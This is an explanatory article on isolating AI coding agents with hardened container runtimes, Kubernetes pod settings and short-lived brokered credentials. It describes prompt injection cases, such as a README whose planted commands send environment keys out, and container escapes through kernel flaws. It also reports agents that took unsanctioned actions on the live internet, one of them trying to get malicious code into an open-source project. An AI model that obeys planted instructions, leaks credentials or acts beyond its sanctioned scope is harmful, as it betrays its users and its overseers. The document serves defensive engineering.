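# Hardened Runtimes and Short-Lived Brokered Credentials for AI Agents That Execute Code

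## Agents that run code and what they can reach

An AI agent is a program that repeatedly prompts a language model for the next step and uses tools to carry it out. Many agents have a tool that runs code. The model writes a script or shell command, and the agent executes it and returns the output to the model. The code can use anything its environment gives it access to, which often includes files, network connections and passwords unrelated to the task.

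Hardened container runtimes and credential brokers both narrow that reach. A hardened runtime puts a stronger boundary around the running code. A credential broker is a service between the agent and the systems it uses. It either issues narrow, short-lived credentials or keeps credentials away from the agent's code altogether. Organisations that run agents may also have to satisfy auditors, who work from published standards. The CIS Benchmarks, from the Center for Internet Security, list secure settings for particular products, with a test for each setting. COBIT, from the professional association ISACA, is a framework for governing information technology. Its "Deliver, Service and Support" (DSS) domain covers the day-to-day running of services, including security.

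### The agent loop

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a failing test. The agent needs three outside services: a package registry, to download the libraries the project depends on; a code host such as GitHub, which stores the repository and will receive the fix; and one cloud storage bucket, which holds the data files the test loads.

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a program works. The paper covers general-purpose assistants and excludes coding agents, but the cycle is the same. The software around the model, called the runtime or harness, sends the model a list of messages containing standing instructions, descriptions of the tools and the user's request. If the reply contains a tool call, the harness runs that tool, adds the result to the list and sends the list back. The loop ends when the model signals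 that the task is complete or when the harness reaches its step limit. For the failing test, one round might run the test and return an error about a missing library, the next might install the library, and a later one might run a short script that fetches a data file from the bucket.

The model's reply is only text until the harness acts on it. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes the reply as a proposal, made up of a tool name and arguments, and concludes that the harness is the natural place to apply rules because it performs the action. This works less well for a tool that runs code than for one that reads a single file. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* points out that once a command has started its own process, the agent application can no longer see or control what that process does. For example, an agent allowed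 to run a project's tests can in effect run anything the test files contain. NVIDIA therefore recommends that the operating system enforce the limits underneath the application, where they cover every process however it started.

### What the code can reach from an ordinary container

The code usually runs in a container. To open a file or send network traffic, a program must make a system call to the kernel, the core of the operating system. A container is a group of processes to which the kernel presents a restricted view of the machine, with its own list of processes, its own network stack and what seems to be its own filesystem. O'Reilly's *Container Isolation* notes that a container looks a lot like a virtual machine from the inside but is not one, because a virtual machine has its own kernel. Kubernetes, the most widely used system for running containers across many machines, starts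 them in pods, each holding one or more containers.

A container is one form of sandbox, a confined environment for code that isn't fully trusted. Its settings determine how confined the code is. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) describes a coding agent, much like the one fixing the test, that runs in a container with a shell, API keys in its environment, network access to internal services and write access to a shared filesystem. The code it runs can use all of these without bypassing any restrictions.

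The kernel is the first concern because every system call from the container goes to the host's kernel, which all the other containers on that machine share. Podala Narasimha (2026), in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, notes that one exploitable kernel flaw is enough for code to escape the container. The code then controls the host, and probably the neighbouring containers too.

The agent needs access to the files in the repository, and whoever set up the container may have mounted other directories beside it. Attackers look for secrets in these files, and NVIDIA gives as examples `.env` files with API tokens, often inside the project itself, and the directory that holds a user's SSH keys for logging in to other machines. Write access is also a risk because a shell runs certain startup files automatically, so code that can edit one of them can run again later, possibly outside the sandbox.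 Exposure is greater without a container. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) finds that many frameworks for skills, which are add-on packages of instructions and scripts, run directly on the user's machine and give each installed skill the full privileges of its host process.

Environment variables are named values that a process inherits from the program that started it, and they are a common way to give a program its passwords. Every command the agent runs inherits them too. Goel tested this with a small agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, and secrets leaked into output, logs or network requests in all ten runs. Removing the secrets from the environment took little effort and stopped the leaks in every run, and the agent still finished its task each time. Ten runs of one synthetic scenario don't show how often such leaks happen in practice.

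Kubernetes adds its own credential, a token. A token is a piece of data, usually signed, that a program presents to a service to show what it may do. Its scope is the set of actions and resources it permits, and its time to live (TTL) is how long it stays valid after issue. According to Kubernetes' *Service Accounts*, every pod gets a token for a service account, an identity meant for programs rather than people, unless the operator turns this off with the `automountServiceAccountToken` setting. The token appears as a file inside the pod, and anyone who copies it can use it until it expires or the cluster invalidates it. But these tokens have been short-lived and rotated automatically since version 1.22, and where Kubernetes' role-based permissions are on, the default account can do little beyond finding out which API functions exist. The danger comes from accounts that an administrator has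 given more permissions, perhaps for another program in the same pod.

The cloud metadata address is easier to overlook. A rented cloud machine can query a special local address for facts about itself, and AWS's *Restrict the use of host networking and block access to instance metadata* explains that the same service also hands out credentials for the machine's own cloud role. For a Kubernetes machine on AWS, that role includes permission to attach network interfaces and to look up information about the cluster, none of which helps to fix a test. Whether a pod can get these credentials depends on the provider and even on how someone launched the machine:

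- On Azure's Kubernetes service every pod can reach the metadata address by default. Blocking it is an opt-in preview feature that Microsoft's *Block pod access to the Azure Instance Metadata Service (IMDS) endpoint (preview)* does not recommend for production.
- On managed groups of machines running Amazon Linux 2023, AWS sets a default limit of one network hop, which stops containers from getting the machine's credentials. If the operator supplies a custom machine image in the launch template, the default becomes two, and that is far enough to reach a container.

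Kubernetes' *Network Policies* states that, by default, a pod may open any outbound connection. An operator can write a policy that restricts this egress (traffic leaving the pod), but even a correct policy has no effect unless the cluster's network software supports such policies. The agent fixing the test can therefore reach the whole internet by default, although it needs only three destinations and a route to its model.

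Most of this reach is what security researchers call ambient authority, meaning permissions a program has merely because of where it runs. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) defines it as authority that its user exercises without selecting it. The paper gives the example of a Unix program opening a file. The program names the file but presents no credential, and whether the request succeeds depends on the account the program runs under.

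The script that fetches the data file behaves in the same way. It names the bucket and the file but probably not a credential, because cloud client libraries look for one on their own, in environment variables, in credential files and at the metadata address. If the credential they find covers forty buckets, a script written to read one of them can reach all forty, and nothing in its text shows this. Miller and colleagues connected ambient authority to the old problem of the confused deputy, a program that somebody manipulates into misusing its own authority. In the classic example, a compiler has permission to write to a billing file that its users cannot access directly, and a user destroys the bills by naming that file as the place for the compiler's output.

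### Prompt injection and the hostile agent

A language model is unusually vulnerable to the confused deputy problem because it receives trusted instructions and untrusted content in a single stream of text. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) defines prompt injection as instructions that someone places in outside content to make a model do what its user did not ask for. Nearly everything a coding agent works with is outside content. *Authority Is Not a String* counts only the user's request, the developer's standing instructions and the user's private settings as trusted. File contents, command output and project configuration files are untrusted because any contributor to the repository might have written them. NVIDIA adds pull requests, repository history and responses from outside tool servers to the list of untrusted sources.

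An attacker can therefore steal the credentials in the example without attacking the container. In Goel's simple version, a README file suggests shell commands as part of analysing the code, the agent runs them, the commands inherit the keys from the environment, and an outbound request sends the keys out. From that point the agent is hijacked, meaning the attacker steers what it does. Podala Narasimha, following other writers, says serious harm typically needs three things in one session: untrusted input, access to something sensitive, and a way to communicate externally or change things. An ordinary container provides all three by default.

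How often prompt injection works against current models is disputed, and reported results changed considerably in 2026. In June, Anthropic reported that its Mythos 5 model had the best result yet on a prompt injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. In August, the developer Simon Willison, who gave the attack its name, described a test that Anthropic had commissioned from an outside firm. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models running in Anthropic's coding tool with its automatic safety check on. Later that month, the researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack on the same tool that worked about 80% of the time (Willison, 2026). Willison later accepted a reader's objection that this was not strictly prompt injection, because the model never followed a planted instruction. It ran code whose effect it had misjudged, though the difference has little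 practical importance for the owner of the credentials.

The 720 failed attacks are evidence of progress. If they were a random sample of what attackers will try, they would put the true success rate below about 0.4% with 95% confidence. But the test covered only 72 scenarios fixed in advance, and attackers can try others. Filters on incoming text do not remove this risk. OpenAI says they usually miss fully developed attacks, which now resemble the social engineering that works on people. In Goel's experiment, the agent obeyed planted instructions in nine runs out of ten without a content filter and still did so in five out of ten with one. An official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, whose post The Record reported, said there is a good chance that nobody will ever properly mitigate prompt injection. The official also compared it to the confused deputy problem, but said the traditional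 fixes do not carry over to language models.

Many security engineers respond by no longer relying on the model at all. Podala Narasimha starts from the assumption that "we grant the attacker the agent", meaning that once an injection succeeds, the attacker chooses every later tool call and its arguments, and the controls must still hold. The model, the agent's process and any code it generates all count as hostile. The trusted components are the kernel and container runtime (to the extent their isolation warrants it), the services that check policy and the service that issues identities. Pirch and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by comparing the model to a user of an operating system, whose actions the system must check whatever the user intends.

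This is a stricter starting point than Goel's, which treats agents as "benign but fallible". It takes no account of training that makes hijacking rarer, and it can lead to restrictions that are unnecessary for a well-behaved agent. But an operator who designs for a hostile agent does not have to know whether hijacking attempts succeed 0.4% or 80% of the time, or to reconsider the design each time a new model comes out.

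The same controls also help when there is no attacker. Podala Narasimha thinks runaway loops, such as an agent that keeps restarting a broken service and makes the outage worse, are the most likely harm in practice, because they require no adversary. In one of Goel's scenarios, the agent used the shell in four runs out of ten when simple file tools would have been enough. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute was testing models on hacking exercises when, by its own account, quoted by Willison, agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 19 instances across 122 attempts. One agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project that it seems to have mistaken for part of the exercise. The models had been set to attack, with some of their developers' safeguards switched off, so the rate does not apply to an agent fixing a test. The institute had deliberately given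 the agents internet access, so none of them had escaped from anything.

### Where to put the boundary

There are three main views about what to do. The first is that operators should isolate the code by replacing the ordinary container runtime with one such as gVisor, Kata Containers or Firecracker, which puts another layer between the code and the host's kernel. The second is that the agent needs credentials, but they should be of little use to a thief, such as a token that can read only one storage bucket and expires within minutes. The third is that the agent's code should hold no credentials, and a proxy outside the sandbox should add them to approved requests on their way out.

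Most deployments combine these controls, and most of the advice recommends doing so. Podala Narasimha's design uses isolated sandboxes, gives short-lived tokens to the components that need them, and keeps secrets on separate tool servers. Sources disagree about which control has to hold when the others are misconfigured. NVIDIA's security team makes limits on egress and file writes mandatory, but only recommends a separate kernel and injecting secrets from outside. Podala Narasimha puts more emphasis on keeping secrets from the agent, arguing that it cannot leak what it never sees, even if the network rules are wrong.

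## First view: isolate the code with a stronger container runtime

An agent's code runs without anyone reviewing it first, and one exploitable flaw in the shared kernel is enough for that code to escape an ordinary container. Operators can't patch flaws they don't know about. People who hold the first view therefore want another barrier underneath the code that still holds after an attacker has taken over the agent. Google's *Unleashing autonomous AI agents* (2025) calls running unverified generated code a fundamental security gap, especially in environments that also hold proprietary data. Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026), in *AI Code Sandboxes*, add that the boundary needs to be stronger because models are becoming more capable attackers.

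A stronger runtime is meant to protect the host and neighbouring containers, but it does not prevent every harm a hijacked agent can do. In Goel's experiment, the agent leaked keys from its environment variables without attacking the kernel, so a stronger runtime would not have stopped it. This helps explain why NVIDIA only recommends a separate kernel but requires the controls that block the simple attacks its security team has seen in practice.

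### Opening a file under each runtime

Suppose the script for the failing test opens its data file, `/workspace/data.csv`. On Linux, the script does this with the `openat` system call, and the runtime determines how that call is handled.

runc, the usual container runtime, sets up the container, starts the program and then takes no part in its system calls. The restrictions it sets up are features of the host's kernel. Namespaces create the container's restricted view of the machine. Control groups, or cgroups, limit how much memory and processor time it can use. Seccomp is a filter that makes the kernel refuse certain system calls. When the script calls `openat`, the kernel consults the seccomp filter, which practically always allows this call because few programs can work without opening files. The kernel then looks up the path in the container's own view of the filesystem, checks the user's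 permissions and opens the file. It counts the memory that the file takes up against the container's cgroup.

The host kernel does all this work. The boundary holds only if every part of the kernel that the container can reach through permitted calls is free of exploitable bugs. The same is true of runc, which has high privileges while it builds the container. *Goldilocks Isolation* (Moore and Zenla, 2025) lists seven flaws from 2022 to 2024 that let code escape from containers, one of them in runc. Moore and Zenla work for Edera, which makes a competing runtime.

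gVisor, which Google developed, puts a user-space kernel between the program and the host. According to *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* (2025), it has two parts. The Sentry handles the container's system calls, and a proxy called the Gofer deals with the host about files. When the script calls `openat`, gVisor catches the call and passes it to the Sentry, which looks up the path and checks permissions in its own code. If the file is on the host, the Sentry gets access to it with the Gofer's help, although the division of work between them has changed over time. The script receives a file handle that is valid only inside the sandbox.

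The Sentry runs as a process on the host and needs only a limited set of the host's system calls. The boundary holds as long as the Sentry has no exploitable bugs. An attacker who uses one to take over the Sentry will usually need a second bug, in the Gofer or in the small part of the host kernel that the Sentry can call. *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface* still ranks gVisor below full virtualisation because gVisor relies on the host's operating system. The paper also notes that gVisor lacks some system calls, so it runs fewer programs than Docker.

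Firecracker and Kata Containers use virtual machines. Firecracker is a virtual machine monitor, the host program that creates a virtual machine and supplies its virtual disk, network card and other devices. It supplies very few devices, which leaves less code to attack. Kata Containers is a container runtime that puts each Kubernetes pod in a lightweight virtual machine, using Firecracker or another monitor. With either one, `openat` goes to the virtual machine's own guest kernel, which looks up the path, checks permissions and returns the handle. If the data isn't in its memory yet, the guest kernel requests blocks from its virtual disk, and the monitor reads them from a disk image on the host. The file name never reaches the host kernel. Kata can also share a directory from the host, but then the service that shares it must be free of bugs too.

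Code that takes over the guest kernel is still inside the virtual machine. To escape, it needs a bug in the monitor, the processor's virtualisation features or KVM, the part of Linux that uses those features. KVM belongs to the host's kernel, so, as Moore and Zenla object, anyone who relies on it still has to trust that whole kernel. But a guest can reach far less of the kernel than a container can. *Aquifer* (2026), a paper on starting microVMs (small virtual machines of this kind) faster, describes the interface between guest and host as much smaller and more stable.

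Andronchik and Lokhmakov measured part of the difference. They installed five sandbox products with default settings on the same kind of server, running Linux 6.8, and ran a light and a heavy job a hundred times in each. They counted how many different host system calls each product's isolation layer made. The table gives their results for the three runtimes discussed here.

| | runc (in Daytona) | gVisor | Firecracker (in E2B) |
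|---|---|---|---|
| Different host system calls, light job | 57 | 33 | 13 |
| Different host system calls, heavy job | 62 | 41 | 13 |
| System calls the filter allows | no filter | 84 | 55 |
| Kernel version the code sees | the host's, 6.8.0 | gVisor's own, 4.19.0-gvisor | the guest's, 6.1.158 |

These numbers measure how much of the host's kernel is reachable, not how many bugs it contains. The missing filter is Daytona's choice, since runc can apply one.

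Their other results complicate the ranking. The runtime projects usually had a fix ready on the day they disclosed a flaw, but products built on those runtimes could lag far behind. By default, the self-hosted version of E2B still installed a Firecracker build that E2B had last changed 399 days earlier. gVisor was the strongest of the five on fuzzing (automated testing with malformed input), and none of the three microVM products had continuous public fuzzing. A short record of published flaws may therefore mean only that few people have looked for them.

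### Choosing the runtime in Kubernetes

Kubernetes selects a runtime for each pod through a setting called RuntimeClass. Kubernetes' *Runtime Class* describes the set-up, which looks like this for gVisor:

1. On each node (a machine in the cluster), the administrator installs gVisor and gives it a handler name, such as `runsc`. The name goes in the configuration of containerd or CRI-O, the programs that manage containers on a node.
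2. The administrator creates a RuntimeClass object in the cluster. It has two important fields, its own name, here `gvisor`, and the name of the handler.
3. Whoever writes the pod's specification adds the line `runtimeClassName: gvisor`.
4. When the cluster assigns the pod to a node, the kubelet, a Kubernetes program on that node, looks up the class and starts the containers with its handler.

If the pod names a class that doesn't exist, or the node can't run the handler, the pod fails and Kubernetes records an error. If the pod omits the field, it starts normally under the default runtime, usually runc. Forgetting one line can therefore remove the whole boundary without interrupting the agent as it fixes tests. Operators can prevent this with an admission rule that makes the cluster reject pods without the field, or by creating all sandboxes from a template that includes it.

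RuntimeClass has two optional settings that matter for virtual machines. One restricts the pods to nodes that support the runtime, and the other declares the extra memory and processor time each pod needs, so that Kubernetes doesn't put too many on one node. The Kubernetes documentation recommends letting only cluster administrators change RuntimeClass objects. Anyone else who could edit the `gvisor` class could switch it back to runc.

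Kubernetes' *gVisor Isolation* has the operator check that gVisor is active by printing each pod's runtime class. This confirms which runtime the pod's configuration requests. Running `uname -a` inside the sandbox is a more direct test because it prints the version of the kernel that handles the call. In Andronchik and Lokhmakov's measurements, that version ended in "gvisor".

### A hardened pod, line by line

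Podala Narasimha gives a full specification for a sandbox that runs generated code. These are its main lines, and what they would mean for the agent fixing the test:

- `runtimeClassName: gvisor` selects the runtime. On Azure's Kubernetes service the value would be `kata-vm-isolation`.
- `automountServiceAccountToken: false` keeps the Kubernetes token out of the pod. Fixing a test doesn't involve calling Kubernetes, so the agent loses nothing. Kubernetes' *Runtime API* has a special rule for sandbox templates that leave this field unset, and writing it out avoids depending on that rule.
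- `runAsNonRoot: true` makes Kubernetes refuse to start the container as root, the administrator account. In an ordinary container, root is normally the same user as root on the host, though with fewer powers.
- `seccompProfile: {type: RuntimeDefault}` turns on the runtime's standard system call filter. Kubernetes leaves the filter off unless the pod or the node's configuration asks for it.
- `allowPrivilegeEscalation: false` stops a program from gaining more privileges than the process that started it.
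- `capabilities: {drop: ["ALL"]}` takes away the container's capabilities, which are the separate powers that Linux divides root's authority into, such as changing network settings.
- `readOnlyRootFilesystem: true` prevents the code from altering the programs and libraries in the container's image. The only writable place in the listing is a scratch volume of 512 MiB at `/workspace`. The agent would have to download the repository there and install the missing library there too, which some package managers will only do with extra configuration.
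- `resources: limits` allows one processor core, 1 GiB of memory and 512 MiB of temporary storage. This keeps a runaway job from starving its neighbours, but a large build would need more.

The listing also identifies the container's image by a cryptographic hash, so a node cannot run a different image published under the same name. Outbound traffic needs a separate network policy.

Most of these lines are worth having under any runtime, but what they protect varies. For example, dropping capabilities under runc limits what the code can do through the host's kernel. Under Kata, the limit applies to the guest kernel, which the virtual machine still separates from the host.

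### Agent Sandbox and the three large clouds

An operator who wants a fresh pod like this for every session needs a way to create pods quickly and clean them up. In November 2025 Google announced Agent Sandbox, an open-source project that does this, under SIG Apps, one of the groups that develop Kubernetes. The Kubernetes *Documentation* describes Agent Sandbox as a platform for isolated workloads that run as a single long-lived container, keep their state and have a stable identity.

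The project adds four types of object to Kubernetes: Sandbox, SandboxTemplate, SandboxWarmPool and SandboxClaim. Red Hat, which distributes its own build, explains how they work together. An administrator writes a SandboxTemplate containing the pod's specification and a SandboxWarmPool that sets how many sandboxes to keep ready, such as ten. Agent Sandbox starts that many in advance. When the developer asks for the failing test to be fixed, the software around the agent creates a SandboxClaim. The claim receives one of the waiting sandboxes, and the pool starts a replacement. The claim can also set a time limit, after which Agent Sandbox shuts the sandbox down.

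Red Hat says a warm pool lets a session start in milliseconds instead of seconds or minutes, and Kubernetes (2026) likewise says it effectively eliminates cold starts. However, the idle sandboxes in the pool take up memory. Podala Narasimha wants each sandbox to serve only one session, since a reused sandbox could carry planted instructions or data from one user to the next.

Agent Sandbox doesn't isolate anything by itself. Red Hat warns that unless the template selects a runtime such as Kata, the code still runs on the node's own kernel. Red Hat thinks sharing the node's kernel can be acceptable when every interface is read-only and access is tightly limited, but an agent that writes and runs its own code doesn't meet those conditions. Red Hat sells the Kata-based product it recommends, but the technical point holds regardless. The project's *Warm Pool Quickstart* includes a hardened template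 that uses gVisor and limits outbound traffic to DNS lookups.

Agent Sandbox is still changing fast. *Agent Sandbox updates* (Kuo, 2026) announced releases up to version 0.4.3 in May; version 0.1.1 had been announced in February. The usual Kubernetes command for connecting a developer's machine directly to a pod doesn't work with gVisor or Kata, so the project supplies a small router instead.

How much of this an operator has to build depends on the cloud. Podala Narasimha compared the managed Kubernetes services of Amazon (EKS), Microsoft (AKS) and Google (GKE) as they stood in late 2026:

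| | Managed isolation | Agent Sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| GKE | gVisor | managed add-on, with warm pools and claims |
| AKS | Kata virtual machines, on Azure Linux nodes only | open-source version, with a documented Kata example |
| EKS | none | open-source version |

On EKS, the operator has to install gVisor or Kata on dedicated nodes and keep it patched. The 399-day-old Firecracker build suggests that patching is easy to neglect, even for a company that sells sandboxes. Kata also needs the processor's virtualisation features, but most cloud machines are themselves virtual machines and may not expose them. In early 2025, Moore and Zenla put the cheapest Amazon machine without its own virtualisation layer at more than $4 an hour, compared with less than a cent for the smallest ordinary one. gVisor doesn't need the virtualisation features, so it is the easier choice on EKS.

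### What the isolation costs

Moore and Zenla compared start-up times on a server with an eight-core Intel Xeon processor and 16 GB of memory. Each container had four virtual processors and 4 GB of memory, and its image was already on the machine. Over five runs, Docker with runc took an average of 0.57 seconds to start a container, gVisor took 0.68, Kata 1.9 and Firecracker 2.4.

Lower figures for Firecracker are common. *Tracekit Box* (2026), which chose Firecracker because it starts fast enough to give every job its own virtual machine, cites boot times in the low hundreds of milliseconds. That number comes from the original 2020 Firecracker paper and covers only booting the virtual machine, whereas Moore and Zenla timed everything up to a running container. The overheads published when gVisor was new are also mostly outdated, because gVisor now catches system calls by a different method.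 runc's time also depends heavily on what researchers include. *Performance Study of Serverless Workloads in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) timed runc alone, inside virtual machines, at about 65 milliseconds. Most of Docker's half second therefore probably goes to the software around runc, though the two measurements were made on different machines.

A two-second startup matters little to an agent that starts its sandbox once and spends ten minutes on a test, but it matters more to a service that creates a sandbox for every request. The service can keep a warm pool or restore each microVM from a snapshot, a saved copy of one that has already booted. *Aquifer* calls snapshots the main remedy for slow microVM starts, because the host has to set up new virtual hardware for each microVM and can't simply copy a running process.

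The memory overhead of microVMs is harder to hide, since each one has its own kernel and file cache. In *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) describe the platform on which the Chinese AI company DeepSeek trains and tests agents. One cluster of about 160 machines runs about 3 million sandboxes a day, and a single machine can hold up to 3,200 containers or 800 microVMs. The containers and microVMs do different jobs, so the fourfold difference isn't a reliable measure of overhead.

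Huang and colleagues also tested ways to reduce Firecracker's memory use. They ran a real training workload on servers with two 96-core AMD processors and 1.5 TB of memory. Letting the microVMs share one copy of their cached files cut peak memory use by 40.2%, but peak processor use rose from 26.5% to 41.4%. Returning idle memory to the host barely changed peak memory use but cut total memory use over time by 21.2%.

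DeepSeek's choices are also evidence that not all generated code needs its own kernel. It runs most software engineering tasks, the closest match to fixing a test, in ordinary containers, and uses microVMs for security exercises and agents that operate a graphical desktop. But its sandboxes are on a separate network from the training servers, and an escape there would probably do less damage than one in a cluster full of customer data.

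Once the code is running, the slowdown depends on what it does. *Caging the Agents* (2026) reports that, for healthcare agents, gVisor added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection and made sequential file reads about 20 to 40% slower. The paper describes this as acceptable because each call to the model takes between half a second and three seconds. That reasoning is fair for agents that mostly call outside services, but less reassuring for a coding agent, which may spend much of its time installing packages and compiling.

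Moore and Zenla's test of compiling the Linux kernel is more relevant there. With eight virtual processors and 16 GB of memory, Edera's runtime took 5% longer than Docker, and they describe it as 59% faster than gVisor and 52% faster than Kata. Depending on how those percentages are read, gVisor took between 1.6 and 2.6 times as long as Docker, and Kata between 1.6 and 2.2 times. In a test of 10,000 requests to the web server nginx, Docker's time was 15 milliseconds and gVisor's was 220. Kata and Firecracker, which use microVMs, both created processes faster than Docker, probably because the guest kernel can do that without involving the host. All of these figures come from Edera, which has a rival product, so independent tests on builds and package installs would be more useful to anyone choosing a runtime for coding agents.

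### Lighter sandboxes on developers' machines

Many coding agents run on a developer's laptop, beside SSH keys and other projects, rather than in a cluster. Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Sandlock*, argue that containers and microVMs are poorly suited to this setting. An agent may start dozens of short commands a minute, so a delay of a few hundred milliseconds on each is noticeable. Containers need images, microVMs need virtualisation support, and many developers can't freely use administrator rights on their machines.

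Wang and Zheng's alternative, Sandlock, confines an ordinary process using existing Linux features, without root access, an image or a virtual machine. Its design depends on when each rule can be decided. Some rules are fixed before the program starts, such as which directories it may read. The kernel enforces these through seccomp and Landlock, a Linux feature that lets an unprivileged process restrict its own access to files, network ports and other processes.

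Other rules depend on what the program does as it runs, such as which host it connects to. For these, the kernel pauses the system call and notifies a supervisor process outside the sandbox. The supervisor copies the request, checks the copy, and either rejects the call or carries it out for the program. Because the supervisor works from its own copy, the program can't change the destination after the check. If neither the kernel nor the supervisor can check an operation reliably, Sandlock denies it. Sandlock won't run on Linux versions before 6.12 because their version of Landlock lacks features it needs.

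When the test script opens its data file under Sandlock, the host's kernel handles the request, as it does under runc, and Landlock checks that the path is in a permitted directory. Sandlock also has a copy-on-write mode, in which the supervisor sends any changes to a separate directory. The developer can then review the changes and keep or discard them. Different steps of a task can have different permissions. One step might read private data with no network access and pass its output to another that has network access but can't read the original files.

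Wang and Zheng ran their tests on a six-core AMD Ryzen computer with 8 GB of memory and Linux 6.18. A trivial command took about 6 milliseconds under Sandlock, including about 5 of overhead, and roughly 44 times as long under Docker. The database Redis handled 75,200 write requests a second under Sandlock and 75,500 without it, a difference within the normal variation between runs. Under Docker, it ran at about 76% of the unconfined speed. Network traffic that has to pass through Sandlock's supervisor is slower. A short exchange of messages took 55 microseconds instead of 20, but nobody would notice that delay in a call to a language model.

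If an agent starts a new container for each of forty commands, those start-up times add up to about 10 seconds with Docker and a quarter of a second with Sandlock. An agent can also run every command in one container for the whole session, which then starts only once. Sandlock's speed is a bigger advantage when each command needs its own permissions.

Wang and Zheng tested Sandlock's security with only ten operations, including reading a file outside the permitted directories, connecting to a host that wasn't on the list and starting too many processes. Sandlock allowed or blocked each one as its policy required. These results show that the rules work against a program that openly tries something forbidden, but not how Sandlock would handle code that attacks the kernel, because the threat model excludes kernel vulnerabilities. Wang and Zheng still recommend a microVM for hostile code on machines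 that several customers share.

Sandboxes that rely on the operating system are already common on laptops. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) classifies the sandboxes built into Claude Code, Codex, Gemini and Grok Build as using either the operating system or a language runtime for isolation. On a Mac, the operating system isolates code with Seatbelt.

Prasakis prefers microVMs for laptops too. Like Podala Narasimha, Prasakis assumes a hostile agent, in this case one with full privileges inside the sandbox, so the kernel vulnerabilities that Wang and Zheng set aside matter. Code in a microVM runs on a stripped-down guest kernel and would have to break through the virtual machine monitor to reach the host. Prasakis is more cautious about Seatbelt and Landlock, saying that a fair comparison with microVMs depends on the threat model and needs its own study.

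Few developers seem to be choosing microVMs, even if they are safer. Prasakis surveyed 80 people, 68 of whom used coding agents. Only 26 of those 68 were running their agent in any kind of isolated environment, and 35 never had, including 21 who had never considered it. Current and former users of isolated environments complained most about getting network ports to work, setting up their tools again from scratch and sharing files with the host. The sample was small, and because a third of respondents worked in security, Prasakis expects use among developers in general to be even lower.

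SideKernel is Prasakis's attempt to remove these obstacles on Macs. It starts a microVM in the current directory, automatically makes its network ports available on the host, and copies the user's Claude Code settings into it. Prasakis also classified 22 sandboxes, including SideKernel, by how they isolate code. Twelve give the code a separate kernel, seven share the host's kernel, two use a language runtime (one of them together with a container), and Daytona is listed with both shared-kernel and microVM options.

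Five of the microVM tools were put through 23 tests of whether they had a built-in way to do things such as pasting an image or keeping installed packages after a restart. SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes each passed 19, and Microsandbox, Shuru and SmolVM each passed 12. These tests measure convenience, not how well the tools would resist an attack. Prasakis wrote both the tests and SideKernel, which has had no formal security review. The results support a narrower reply to Wang and Zheng, that a microVM on a laptop needn't be awkward to use. They don't answer the point about start-up time, which Prasakis didn't measure.

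Prasakis notes that a Linux microVM is unsuitable for testing native macOS applications. SideKernel also gives the agent full access to the directory it starts in, because the agent has to work on those files. A hijacked agent could therefore delete the whole project without leaving the virtual machine. Sandlock's copy-on-write mode would let the developer discard such changes, though Sandlock's boundary against the kernel is weaker.

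## Second view: issue the agent short-lived tokens of its own

Whatever runtime it uses, the agent fixing the test needs credentials to push its fix to GitHub and to read a file from the storage bucket. It can download public packages from the package registry without any. On the second view, the agent should prove its identity and receive a separate token for each purpose, with each token expiring within minutes.

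Two documents from 2026 set out this approach in detail. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo et al., 2026) describes a general framework for identifying agents, called the Agent Identity Management System (AIMS). *Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)* (Hartman, 2026) specifies a broker that issues tokens to agents. Both are Internet-Drafts, which are working papers rather than standards. Anyone can submit one to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's standards.

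### Why an agent needs its own identity

In their draft, Kasselman and colleagues start from the claim that an agent is a workload, the industry's word for a running program. Operators already give web services and batch jobs a verifiable name, called a workload identity, and Kasselman and colleagues see no reason to invent a separate system for agents.

They call static API keys an antipattern for agent identity. A key is a bearer credential, meaning it works for anyone who has a copy. It doesn't identify the program using it, it usually lasts a long time, and replacing it is laborious. Suppose the developer had put a personal GitHub key in the agent's environment. GitHub would record the fix under the developer's name, a second agent with the same key would look identical to the first, and the key would keep working long after the test passed.

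Organisations often share a single credential among all their agents. In *Workload Authorization Grant*, Carleton (2026) explains that the person who creates an agent for a repository or a chat channel usually isn't authorised to issue credentials at the services it will use, so in practice nobody issues one for each agent. Carleton, who works at Anthropic, proposes that a service decide once to trust the platform hosting the agents, then accept each new agent the first time it connects. Carleton describes the draft as exploratory, and many of its sections are still placeholders.

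Hartman illustrates the danger of accumulating keys with LiteLLM, a gateway that companies use to route requests to model providers and that holds keys for many of them. In March 2026 attackers put a credential stealer into its published packages and, by Hartman's account, took an estimated 300 GB or more of compressed credentials, affecting about 500,000 corporate identities. Tokens that lasted a few minutes would have expired by the time anyone had sorted through that much data. But a broker that issues tokens also has to store long-lived credentials, so attackers have the same reason to target it. Hartman rates a compromise of the broker as the most severe threat to the design.

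### From attestation to expiry

Both drafts build on SPIFFE, an open standard for naming workloads. A SPIFFE ID is an address such as `spiffe://example.com/agent/dev-42/session-7f3d`, in which `example.com` is the trust domain, the organisation that vouches for the name. SPIRE is software that implements the standard. In Hartman's design, the agent gets a token to push its fix as follows:

1. A SPIRE program on the node checks facts about the agent before giving it an identity, a process known as attestation. It verifies the machine and then the process that is asking, for example by finding out which pod the process belongs to.
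2. If the facts match what the operator registered, SPIRE issues a SPIFFE Verifiable Identity Document (SVID), a short-lived certificate or signed token that contains the agent's SPIFFE ID. By default it lasts an hour. The agent can't renew it and has to go through attestation again to get another.
3. The agent sends the broker a signed request that names the service, the action, the resource, the scope and the lifetime it wants.
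4. One part of the broker compares the request with its policy and approves it, refuses it or passes it to a person. It may approve a narrower scope than the agent asked for.
5. Another part of the broker fetches a long-lived credential from a vault, uses it to obtain a short-lived token from GitHub, and erases its copy of the long-lived one.
6. The agent receives the token and calls GitHub directly.
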